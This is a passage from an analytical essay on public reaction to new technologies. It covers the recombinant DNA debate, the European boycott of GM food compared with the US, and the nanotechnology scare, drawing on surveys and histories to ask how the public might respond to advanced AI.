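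2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Some dramatic event makes people notice the problem, and they feel confident that society can solve it. The moratorium and the Cambridge hearings supplied the alarm. The optimism came mostly from the scientists, who went home from Asilomar relieved that they had a solution.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that solving the problem would require money and sacrifice. Here most of the direct cost fell on biologists, who made sure that Congress heard about it. The wider cost was medicines that strict rules might delay.
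4. **Gradual decline of interest.** People become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer problem takes their attention. Interest in recombinant DNA declined from late 1977.
5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but the institutions created to deal with it survive. The committee that Cambridge set up in 1977 to oversee the research still exists.

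The sequence fits Downs's theory well, but the reason for the decline does not. Downs thought attention faded while problems remained largely unsolved, whereas interest in recombinant DNA faded mainly because the danger had turned out to be much smaller than people feared. The campaign against nuclear testing fits his theory better, since it declined after 1963 although tests continued underground.

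Peters and Hogwood (1985) compared the cycle with the history of American government organisations and found that governments were busiest creating and reorganising bodies to deal with a problem during or just after the peak of public concern. The recombinant DNA debate fits this pattern. Cambridge passed its law within eight months of the first hearing, while Congress took longer and passed no law.

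### Two years to a public hearing

The Cambridge hearings began 23 months after Berg's letter and about three years after scientists raised the danger at the 1973 conference. By comparison, half a century separated Soddy's warning about atomic energy from the mass protests against fallout. The main evidence that the public became aware so quickly is news coverage, which shows that a great many Americans could have heard of recombinant DNA by the end of 1976, but not how many had, or how many of them were worried.

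This is still a problem for the small-awareness view. People took a technical danger seriously before any accident had happened or any product was on sale, because prominent scientists had stopped their own work and said why. AI researchers' 2026 warnings, covered in a later section, are a chance to see whether that can happen again. But catching something from a nearby laboratory was much easier to imagine than an intelligence explosion is, and the people of Cambridge did not have to believe that the technology would transform the world.

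The protest view also gets some support. Opponents organised early and won a temporary ban, but they did it in one small city with an unusual number of biologists and a mayor who enjoyed fighting Harvard. *Cambridge Day* reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. The environmental group Friends of the Earth went to court to halt all recombinant DNA research but failed. No protests on the scale of the Seabrook demonstrations followed, and most of the fight was over in about two years.

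The controversy ended quickly partly because researchers could test what people feared. They could feed bacteria to mice and count how many fell ill. Nobody has a comparable test for what a superintelligence would do, so a public alarmed about one might be harder to reassure. The public might also get bored, as Downs would expect, before anyone had established whether its fears were justified.

### What Asilomar left out

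People often cite Asilomar as an example of scientists who foresaw a danger and acted in time. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined whether that story is true and what it might teach people who worry about AI, interviewing Berg, David Baltimore and the geneticist George Church, among others. The scientists acted before anyone was known to have been harmed, but it is much harder to say whether they prevented any harm, because most of the experiments proved to be quite safe. They also didn't have to look very far ahead, since several laboratories were already planning the kind of experiments that worried them.

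Critics objected that the scientists had decided in advance what the argument would be about. Asilomar and the Cambridge board both dealt with accidental infection. In March 1977, at a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington, protesters held up a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race. Ted Howard, an activist, told the scientists that engineering microbes would lead to engineering humans. Wald wanted scientists to take up these larger questions, but he understood why people turned with relief to the smaller, more manageable subject of safety. King deliberately focused on safety because he thought it was hard enough just to stop people getting sick.

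Church has complained that the debate ignored terrorists and others who might deliberately misuse the technique. The debate also largely overlooked commercial interests, even though the inventors of gene splicing had applied for a patent and Genentech, the first big biotechnology start-up, had incorporated about two months before the Cambridge hearings.

In February 2025, scientists and historians marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference with a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". One of its five themes was organisms intended for release. Marken, who helped run those discussions, argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that much of the thinking from the 1975 conference equated safety with physical containment, which doesn't help when an organism is meant to live outdoors. This problem had appeared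 by the early 1980s, when researchers wanted to spray crops with "ice-minus", a bacterium modified to reduce frost damage. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*, public concern about the environment delayed approval of a field test for several years, and opposition to genetically modified food later went much further.

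## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

People who forecast mass protest against an intelligence explosion are usually thinking of Europe's reaction to genetically modified (GM) food. Biologists make GM crops by inserting genes into plants using recombinant DNA techniques. Birks (2000) recalled in *GM Foods* that researchers around the world had worked on the technology for some 20 years before it "suddenly came to an impasse". British supermarkets began to drop GM food in 1998, and most of the European market closed to it soon afterwards. Meanwhile, American farmers planted more GM crops, and American shoppers mostly ate GM food without noticing.

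### Two tomatoes and a bean

The first whole GM food sold in the United States was the Flavr Savr tomato, which Calgene, a Californian start-up, had altered to stay firm for transport after ripening on the vine. According to Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1994, and it went on sale three days later with a label and brochures. It cost too much to grow and ship, and Calgene gave up on it within a few years.

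In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled as genetically modified and cost less per gram than ordinary purée, and people bought more than a million. So at least some British shoppers would buy GM food when they knew what it was and it saved them money.

The most commercially important crops offered shoppers much less. In 1996 Monsanto, an American chemical company, began selling soya beans that survive its weedkiller, Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Other companies sold maize with a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Both crops saved farmers work or pesticide, but the food tasted and cost the same. Soya is an ingredient in a large share of processed food, including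 bread, biscuits and margarine, so people could eat it daily without choosing to.

### Soya in the year of mad cow disease

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 one had offered his small daughter a beefburger on camera. Two weeks after the announcement, the European Union (EU) approved imports of Monsanto's soya.

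GM beans made up only about 2% of that year's American harvest, but merchants mixed them with conventional beans. European retailers asked for separate shipments, but the American suppliers refused because their regulators considered the two equivalent. When the ships arrived in the autumn, Greenpeace activists were waiting at the ports.

Two other events in early 1997 made things worse for the industry. In January the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize that hardly any member state had supported. Austria and Luxembourg banned it anyway, and that April more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food. In February scientists in Edinburgh presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) described how headlines moved within a day from triumph to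 "Hitler's dream", and within three days from sheep to eugenics and designer babies. Dolly was unrelated to GM soya, but both stories were about scientists changing living things.

The first blockades came about 22 years after Berg wrote a letter asking biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, but only months after farmers first planted the beans. For most of those 22 years, no genetically modified crops were on sale for people to refuse.

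### From the field to the supermarket

Campaigners began by drawing attention to GM crops, pulling up trial plots in several countries. In January 1998 José Bové and other members of the Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, spoiled a store of GM maize seed in south-west France. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others cut down part of a trial field in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

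Monsanto responded with newspaper advertisements in 1998. The risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt argued in The Independent that the campaign came too soon after the BSE scare, and that the public trusted Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth more than the technology's promoters.

But the campaigners did not need to persuade most shoppers, because they could go to food retailers instead. Gaskell traced the British withdrawals to a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace. The chain was Iceland, a frozen-food retailer, which announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Other chains followed, and Gaskell thought they did so more to protect their competitive position than because they doubted the food was safe.

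A hypothetical example shows why one small chain could start this. Suppose replacing GM ingredients would raise a supermarket's costs by 0.2%, and 3% of its customers care enough about GM food to change shops. While every chain sells GM food, those customers have nowhere else to go. Once one chain stops, each of the others can either pay the extra 0.2% or risk losing the 3%. The other 97% don't affect this choice, because they can still buy every product they wanted.

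The pressure grew much stronger in February 1999. The previous August, Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen, had said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments, and his institute had suspended him. When a group of scientists publicly supported him, the British press ran ten days of alarming headlines, many about "Frankenstein foods". (The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged his experiments flawed.) By the end of April, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco had announced they would remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

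The supermarkets had to find suppliers who could prove that their soya was not GM, and some bought it from Brazil, where GM soya was still illegal. Manufacturers came under the same pressure, and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé also dropped GM ingredients that April.

Supermarkets withdrew genetically modified food only to keep their customers, but the withdrawals also led people to believe that there was something to avoid. Members of Gaskell's focus groups took them as proof that they had been right to worry, and complained that they had eaten unsafe things for years and "nobody told us". The moratorium of 1974 had much the same effect in Cambridge, where people took the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt.

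Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason the European movement succeeded, and that scholars of social movements had paid too little attention to targets other than the state. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, a large share of them under their own brands. This left the chains exposed to any scandal about ingredients, but also made them powerful enough to dictate to their suppliers.

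### How many Europeans objected

The European Commission had been surveying attitudes to biotechnology since 1991 through its Eurobarometer polls. In 1999 it asked 16,082 people whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell found only three common patterns of answers. Supporters thought an application useful, safe and acceptable. Risk-tolerant supporters thought it useful and acceptable but also saw some risk. Opponents thought it useless, risky and wrong. He called people who fitted one of these patterns the "decided public".

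The figures for GM food look quite different depending on whether they include everyone else:

| | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Whole sample, 1996 | Whole sample, 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| No common pattern | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Opponents became a majority of the decided public, which is the result people usually quote. But among all Europeans they grew by only four percentage points, while support fell by eleven and the group with mixed or missing answers grew by seven. So the European market closed when about a quarter of the population was consistently opposed and more than half had no settled view. This shows that a protest does not always have to win over the public first. Greenpeace did not need the undecided majority to agree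 with it, as long as that majority was not attached to GM soya.

Europeans were not hostile to biotechnology in general either. Large majorities of those with an opinion supported genetic tests for inherited diseases and medicines made by modified bacteria. Gaskell concluded that people would tolerate risk if they saw a substantial benefit, and that they saw little benefit in GM food.

Later surveys found no recovery. In 2005, 54% of Europeans agreed that GM food was dangerous and 14% disagreed, according to an account of another Eurobarometer by the campaign group GMWatch (2005). The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) covered 30,800 people in 32 countries. Among those in the EU, 61% did not want GM food encouraged and 23% did. But GM food seems to have become a less prominent worry. When a 2019 survey for the European Food Safety Authority asked people to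 pick their main worries from a list of food issues, 27% chose GM ingredients, fewer than chose antibiotics in meat or pesticides.

### Governments follow

National governments acted after shops had begun to do so. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. They then held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and an approval needed 62, so the other ten countries were five votes short. The Commission could in principle have gone ahead alone, as it had with the maize in 1997, but it did not try. The EU had already stopped approving GM products in October 1998, so some accounts date this *de facto* moratorium from 1998 and others, such as The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, from 1999.

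The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the moratorium in May 2003. The EU ended it a year later by approving a sweetcorn for import. It had already introduced a law requiring labels on food with GM ingredients, with an exemption for accidental traces of up to 0.9%. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

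The victory at the WTO did little for the exporters, because the WTO could require governments to process applications, but no court could make retailers such as Tesco sell the products. Once genetically modified products had to be labelled, most European supermarkets stocked none with the label.

Approvals to *grow* GM crops remained so contentious that in 2015 the EU let each member state opt out without showing that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries did so for their whole territory, and Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia also opted out.

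### The same products in the United States

According to *More than a Food Fight* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, GM seed accounted for more than half of America's soya crop, a quarter of its maize and over 70% of its cotton by 2000. Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) tried to explain in *Worlds apart?* why this troubled Americans so little. They compared a 1996 survey of 17 European countries with a 1997 American survey, and examined press coverage and policy since 1984.

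Europeans were more anxious than Americans and trusted their regulators less. In The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, Gaskell said Europeans were also more likely to associate GM food with "menacing images of adulteration, infection and monsters". The surveys came before the headlines of 1999, so the headlines cannot have created this difference.

However, Americans and Europeans differed less in their opinions of GM food than in their behaviour. *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods* appeared in The Non-GMO Report, a trade publication with an interest in the matter, but it draws on government-funded surveys. In one, 70.9% of Europeans said they did not want GM food. In the other, 90% of Americans wanted it labelled, and 48% said they would not buy vegetables labelled as GM. In 2016 the psychologists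 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of their American sample opposed GM food, and that most of these opponents wanted it banned no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. Americans with these views ate GM food for years, mostly without protesting.

BioCentury's *Promulgating distrust of food* (1999) reported that American campaigners against genetically modified crops were borrowing tactics from Britain. Yet Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, judge that the American movement had a negligible impact, while the British one effectively closed the British market to these crops. Researchers have offered several reasons for the difference.

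The FDA had no recent failure comparable to BSE. Europe had also had other scandals, including one in which French officials let haemophiliacs receive blood products contaminated with HIV. The Wilson Quarterly summarises an argument that much of Europe's resistance came from a loss of confidence in science after events "that have no direct link to genetic engineering". This plausibly explains why Europeans listened to campaigners, but it does not explain the differences within Europe very well. In 1999, among people who had made up their minds, 81% in Greece and 70% in Austria opposed GM food, although neither country had yet confirmed a case of BSE in its own cattle. Britain, which had by far the most cases, was at the European average of 53%. Gaskell attributed part of the Greek result to an intensive national campaign.

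Renewed trust did not restore support for GM food either. According to Nanowerk News' *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010), the 2010 survey showed that the 1990s crisis of confidence no longer dominated, but views about GM food remained entrenched.

Between 1984 and 1996 European newspapers ran more stories about food biotechnology than the *Washington Post* did, and their stories were generally more positive. The *Irish Times* reported a suggestion that the number of headlines, whatever the stories said, had made people suspicious. American surveys of about 1,000 people offer some support. Acceptance slipped between 1997 and 1999, and the industry-funded group that ran the surveys partly blamed coverage of protests (Croasdale, 1999). But newspapers also print more about subjects their readers already worry about, so the number of stories may be as much a result of suspicion as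 a cause of it.

American farmers adopted GM seed quickly and had a lot to lose from a ban. The Wilson Quarterly reported that about a third of the country's $46 billion in food exports came from GM seed. European farmers grew little soya, and fewer of them had trouble with the caterpillars that GM maize killed. Gaskell said that Europeans also tended to value farmland as countryside, while Americans did not think of farms as an amenity.

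In 1990 the EU passed a separate law on modified organisms, which gave every national government a say in each approval. In 1992 the FDA decided that GM food needed no special label if it was otherwise like ordinary food. The American approach gave campaigners fewer places to object, and shoppers could not tell which products to avoid. Californians narrowly voted down compulsory labels in 2012, and national labelling became mandatory only in 2022, when more than 90% of American soya and maize was already GM.

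Maize and soya went into animal feed and thousands of branded products, so no single American buyer could do what Tesco did. There were exceptions. In 1999 Gerber, which made most of the country's baby food, dropped GM ingredients after Greenpeace asked about them, even though its parent company, Novartis, sold GM seed. In 2000 McDonald's told its suppliers it did not want GM potatoes, and Monsanto soon abandoned them. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, largely because American and Canadian farmers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would stop buying from them.

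These products failed in the United States when the public was the same and the regulators were the same ones that had allowed GM soya, which favours Schurman and Munro's explanation. Distrust of regulators helps to explain why the campaign started in Europe, but campaigns on both sides of the Atlantic seem to have succeeded when a few large buyers could refuse the product at little expense.

### What people knew

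The Eurobarometer surveys also tested people's knowledge by asking whether it was true that "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." The statement is false, because every tomato contains tens of thousands of genes. About 35% of Europeans answered correctly in 1996, and the rest answered incorrectly or said they did not know.

Ignorance does not explain why support collapsed, although someone who believed the statement might well think of genes as a contaminant. The proportion of right answers was still about 35% in 1999, after the collapse. Ignorance does not explain the gap between Europe and the United States either, since The Irish Times reported that Americans knew less of the textbook science and supported GM food more.

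The strongest evidence for a link between knowledge and opposition concerns the most committed opponents. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, asked a representative sample of about 500 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions about science and genetics. More extreme opponents scored lower but thought they understood GM food better. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy, but not for climate change.

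These are correlations, so they do not show that ignorance causes opposition or that teaching people genetics would reduce it. The questions also tested school science. A campaigner who gets the size of an electron wrong may still know a great deal about who owns seed patents or how regulators missed BSE, and may base her objection on that knowledge.

Many social scientists thought that officials had misunderstood the public from the start. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues questioned the common assumption that people opposed GM food because they misjudged its risks, and would accept it if trusted sources gave them accurate information. *The politics of GM food*, a 1999 briefing from Britain's ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, listed an inaccurate picture of public perceptions and too narrow a remit for regulators among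 the causes of the controversy. Regulators who assessed only whether a crop was safe to eat could not consider whether anyone needed it or who would control the seed.

The 1999 survey suggests that values mattered. Among opponents, 90% agreed that GM food threatened the natural order, but so did 50% of supporters, who apparently decided that the threat did not matter enough to oppose GM food. This intuition is difficult to correct with facts about genes, because people can know exactly what a modified plant is and still dislike the idea of it.

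Ignorance probably made some frightening claims easier to believe, and the lack of any benefit gave people no reason to examine them. Researchers at Lancaster University had noticed the underlying unease in discussion groups in the winter of 1996–97, in a study that Unilever helped to fund. The company therefore had fairly good warning of the protest two years before it gave in.

### What the protest changed

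Farmers worldwide planted about 4 million acres of GM crops in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The total passed 500 million acres in the early 2020s, mostly in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, India and Canada. The EU allows its farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it is grown in Spain. At its peak in 2013, this maize covered less than 400,000 acres, about a thousandth of the world total for GM crops. By that measure, protest kept GM crops out of most of Europe's fields but barely slowed their spread elsewhere.

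It had more effect on research and investment. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the protests forced some of the largest firms to cut their investment in agriculture, concentrate on a few crops or sell their farm divisions. The chemical company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow a GM potato for industrial starch. It received permission in 2010, and two years later moved the headquarters of its plant research from Germany to North Carolina.

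This had happened before in the German pharmaceutical industry. According to *From Streets to Suites*, a study of pharmaceutical companies, an earlier movement against biotechnology weakened the managers who championed the technology, and some companies then shifted investment away from projects in Germany. In both cases, companies often moved their research abroad instead of giving it up.

Poorer countries felt the effects as well. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused American maize that might be GM. Its government doubted the maize was safe and feared that GM plants would spread and cost the country its exports to Europe.

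The EU has recently relaxed its position on newer methods such as gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the old GM law covered gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, for separate rules, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*.

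The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes two categories of plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced, and once verified they count as conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the old law, with risk assessments, labels and national bans on growing them. The rules apply two years after they come into force, so farmers can't use them before the summer of 2028.

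The old controversy shaped this law. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the change, because those are the traits that arrived in 1996. Organic farming groups still object, but their main concerns are now patents and corporate control. Seed bags for NGT-1 plants will carry a label but the food will not, so campaigners who want to repeat what they did in 1999 will find it harder to tell shoppers which products to avoid.

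### The shopper's power to refuse

An intelligence explosion would have some of the features that made GM food unpopular. A few large companies would be responsible for it, many people would regard it as unnatural, and regulators might have to reassure the public about something they did not fully understand themselves. A scandal that had little to do with the technology could also make people stop believing reassurances beforehand, as BSE did before GM food.

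The largest difference between GM food and AI is that GM food was easier to refuse. Someone who objected to GM soya could buy a different packet of biscuits, which cost about the same and tasted no worse. She did not have to join a march or think the danger was likely. Because acting took so little effort, people could go from hearing about GM food to refusing it while skipping the steps of belief and salience almost entirely. AI systems already do useful things for the people who pay for them, and those people would lose that benefit by giving them up. Gaskell's results for medicines suggest that people who see a clear benefit will accept a good deal of risk.

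To be effective, a consumer boycott also has to affect the people who do the dangerous work. When supermarkets stopped buying GM soya, growers lost their reason to plant it. If consumers stopped using chatbots, AI companies would lose revenue and might slow down considerably, but they could still use their systems to help build more capable ones as long as investors, governments or business customers paid. Opponents of AI have had to look for other ways to apply pressure, such as contesting permission to build data centres.

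Europe's boycott was also only partial. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, most of it GM, and farmers feed nearly all of it to animals. The law does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from these animals, and most shoppers have never objected to them. The public would see about as little of an AI system designing its successor inside a company's laboratory as it sees of this feed.

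## Nanotechnology: a predicted backlash that stayed small

*From Bio to Nano*, a comparison of biotechnology and nanotechnology, describes widespread speculation that nanotechnology would meet as much public resistance as GM food had. People speculated this because nanotechnology seemed to be at about the stage biotechnology had reached around 1980. The case is useful because they recorded their forecast of a backlash before anyone knew the outcome.

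Most scientists use "nanotechnology" to mean making and studying materials with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The American engineer Eric Drexler, who made the word popular, meant something far more ambitious.

### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things by placing molecules exactly where a program specified. A single assembler could never finish anything large enough to see, so it would first build copies of itself. In Drexler's example, each copy takes 1,000 seconds, so the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours (36,000 seconds). They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the earth in less than two days, if they did not run out of raw materials first.

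Self-replicating machines in a laboratory flask would run out of raw materials almost immediately. Drexler worried about machines tough enough to survive outdoors and feed on whatever they found, which might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

People who wrote about assemblers often wrote about the Singularity too. Drexler thought assemblers would make computers fast enough for advanced AI, which would then design better assemblers. Vinge discussed Drexler's ideas in his 1993 paper, and Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI quickly because he feared a nanotechnology war. The two dangers are also similar, since in each a machine makes more machines like itself, or better ones, and the growth compounds until people can no longer stop it.

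### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a much larger audience in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could replicate. A bomb explodes once, "but one bot can become many". Building a nuclear weapon also took rare materials and secret information, whereas he expected that small groups would eventually need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. He also linked nanotechnology to AI, because circuits made from single molecules could make computers a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot.

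Joy first considered two other responses. Some people wanted to escape into space, but he thought humanity might take its problems along. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of defensive nanomachines, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify for technologies that companies were developing for profit, and suggested inspections and an ethical code for scientists that would include a duty to blow the whistle.

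The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He argued that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead (Kurzweil, 2000).

Joy's own history shows how much people's alarm depends on whether they expect a danger soon. He had read Drexler in the 1980s, and in 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not for a long time, and he went back to writing software. He became alarmed again in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics was now practical. He had known about the danger all along, and only his sense of its timing had changed. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody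 has built one.

### The signs of a backlash

Signs of trouble multiplied between 2002 and 2004. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a factory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. Three months later, the science writer Philip Ball said in a talk that the scariest thing of all is what we cannot see (Ball (2003), *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*). The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM seeds, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

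In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, a prominent critic of GM crops, was worried about nanotechnology and had asked scientists to discuss it. Most of the headlines mentioned grey goo. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

Chemists and physicists were trying to separate their field from Drexler's. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler could not work because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without fingers. In December 2003 Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children. The following June, Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that factories using molecular machines would not need anything that could replicate in the wild,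 so nobody would have a good reason to build such a thing.

By the summer of 2004 the prince was also denying that he believed in grey goo. He wrote in a newspaper that he worried about more ordinary harms, and mentioned thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects. The two academies took much the same view in the report they published that July. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and rejected a moratorium. But they thought a substance might be toxic as tiny particles even if it was harmless in larger pieces. They recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until researchers knew more.

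### How many people had heard of it

The academies had also commissioned a survey in early 2004, after *Prey* and a year of headlines about the prince. Only 29% of British adults said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could give any definition of it.

Americans answered similar questions every year from 2006 to 2009, in surveys for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington. In August 2006, 10% of 1,014 adults had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 20% had heard some, and 42% had heard nothing, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) reports that a year later, 6% of another 1,014 adults had heard a lot and 21% had heard some. In 2008 almost half had heard nothing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts'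 *Awareness of and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2008). The share who had heard nothing was probably 37% in 2009, but Technology Law Source's *Survey Says* (2009) gives both 31% and 37%.

The organisers announced in 2006 that awareness had nearly doubled since 2004. But The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008) reported no measurable change since 2004, so the rise was either temporary or never happened. Sales of products made with nanotechnology did grow, reaching $147 billion in 2007 by one estimate, so many Americans were buying these products without having heard of the technology.

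Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys conducted in North America, Europe and Japan from 2002 to 2009. People who thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one, and 44% had no opinion. A protest can succeed even when much of the public is undecided, as most Europeans were about GM food when their market closed to it. In a presentation, Harthorn (2018), one of Satterfield's co-authors, described public acceptance of nanotechnology as conditional and warned that people hardly distinguish between nanomaterials, so a scandal over one could discredit them all.

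"Nanobots", the idea that had worried Joy, came last among the risks people saw in nanotechnology in a survey described by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the American government's research in the field. The researchers in the survey were more worried than the public about health and the environment, which is the reverse of what Slovic found for nuclear power.

### Would information have reassured people?

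The people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it best. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) found that 81% of Americans who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of everyone else. But other people might not come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. The well-informed were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that.

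Kahan's team tested the idea in an experiment on 1,862 American adults in December 2006 and published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* two years later. About 1,500 of them read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read, in random order, a paragraph about possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and a paragraph about possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale, from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

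The researchers also asked 30 questions about values. Individualists want people to look after themselves, while communitarians want society to look after everyone. Hierarchical people are comfortable with differences in rank, while egalitarians want to reduce them. In earlier studies, hierarchical individualists tended to dismiss environmental dangers, and egalitarian communitarians tended to take them seriously.

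| Average score | Definition only | Benefits and risks as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average because it moved the two groups in opposite directions. The groups did not differ significantly without it, but after reading the same two paragraphs, each moved towards the position its values would predict.

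*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes later experiments in which people tended to agree with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. People with different values disagreed less when both sides included experts who seemed to share their values. Telling people that nanotechnology could help with a frightening problem, such as arsenic in groundwater, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier.

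Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was poised to follow nuclear power and GM food into political conflict. That was a strong conclusion to draw from these results, because the two groups ended up only 0.24 points apart on a 1-to-4 scale. Even the egalitarian communitarians, though less enthusiastic than before, remained slightly above the midpoint of 2.5 and on average were not opponents. John Gastil, one of the researchers, made a more careful prediction in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*. He expected attitudes to divide as nanotechnology became more prominent in the media, but it never became prominent enough to test this.

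*Risk perceptions starting to shift* (Priest, Greenhalgh and Kramer, 2009) followed a panel of 76 American citizens whose views had at first resembled those of 177 experts. By the first follow-up survey, the citizens' views had begun to diverge from the experts', but the panel was too small to support strong conclusions about the country as a whole.

### Fear of the public's fear

Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, was more interested in why nanotechnologists expected the public to turn against them. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he argued that they relied on folk theories. He described a folk theory as "a form of expectation, based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked" (quoted in *Nanophobia-phobia*, a 2006 blog post about his article).

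One of these theories was that the public moves from "wow" to "yuck". The chemist Vicki Colvin warned the US Congress in 2003 that nanotechnology might follow this path. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, by the physicist Richard Jones, explains that the standard example was GM organisms, which people had supposedly accepted in the 1970s and rejected in the 1980s and 1990s. Rip doubted this account, and the Cambridge hearings of 1976 support him. Biotechnology caused public alarm at the start, and that alarm had faded long before GM tomatoes went on sale.

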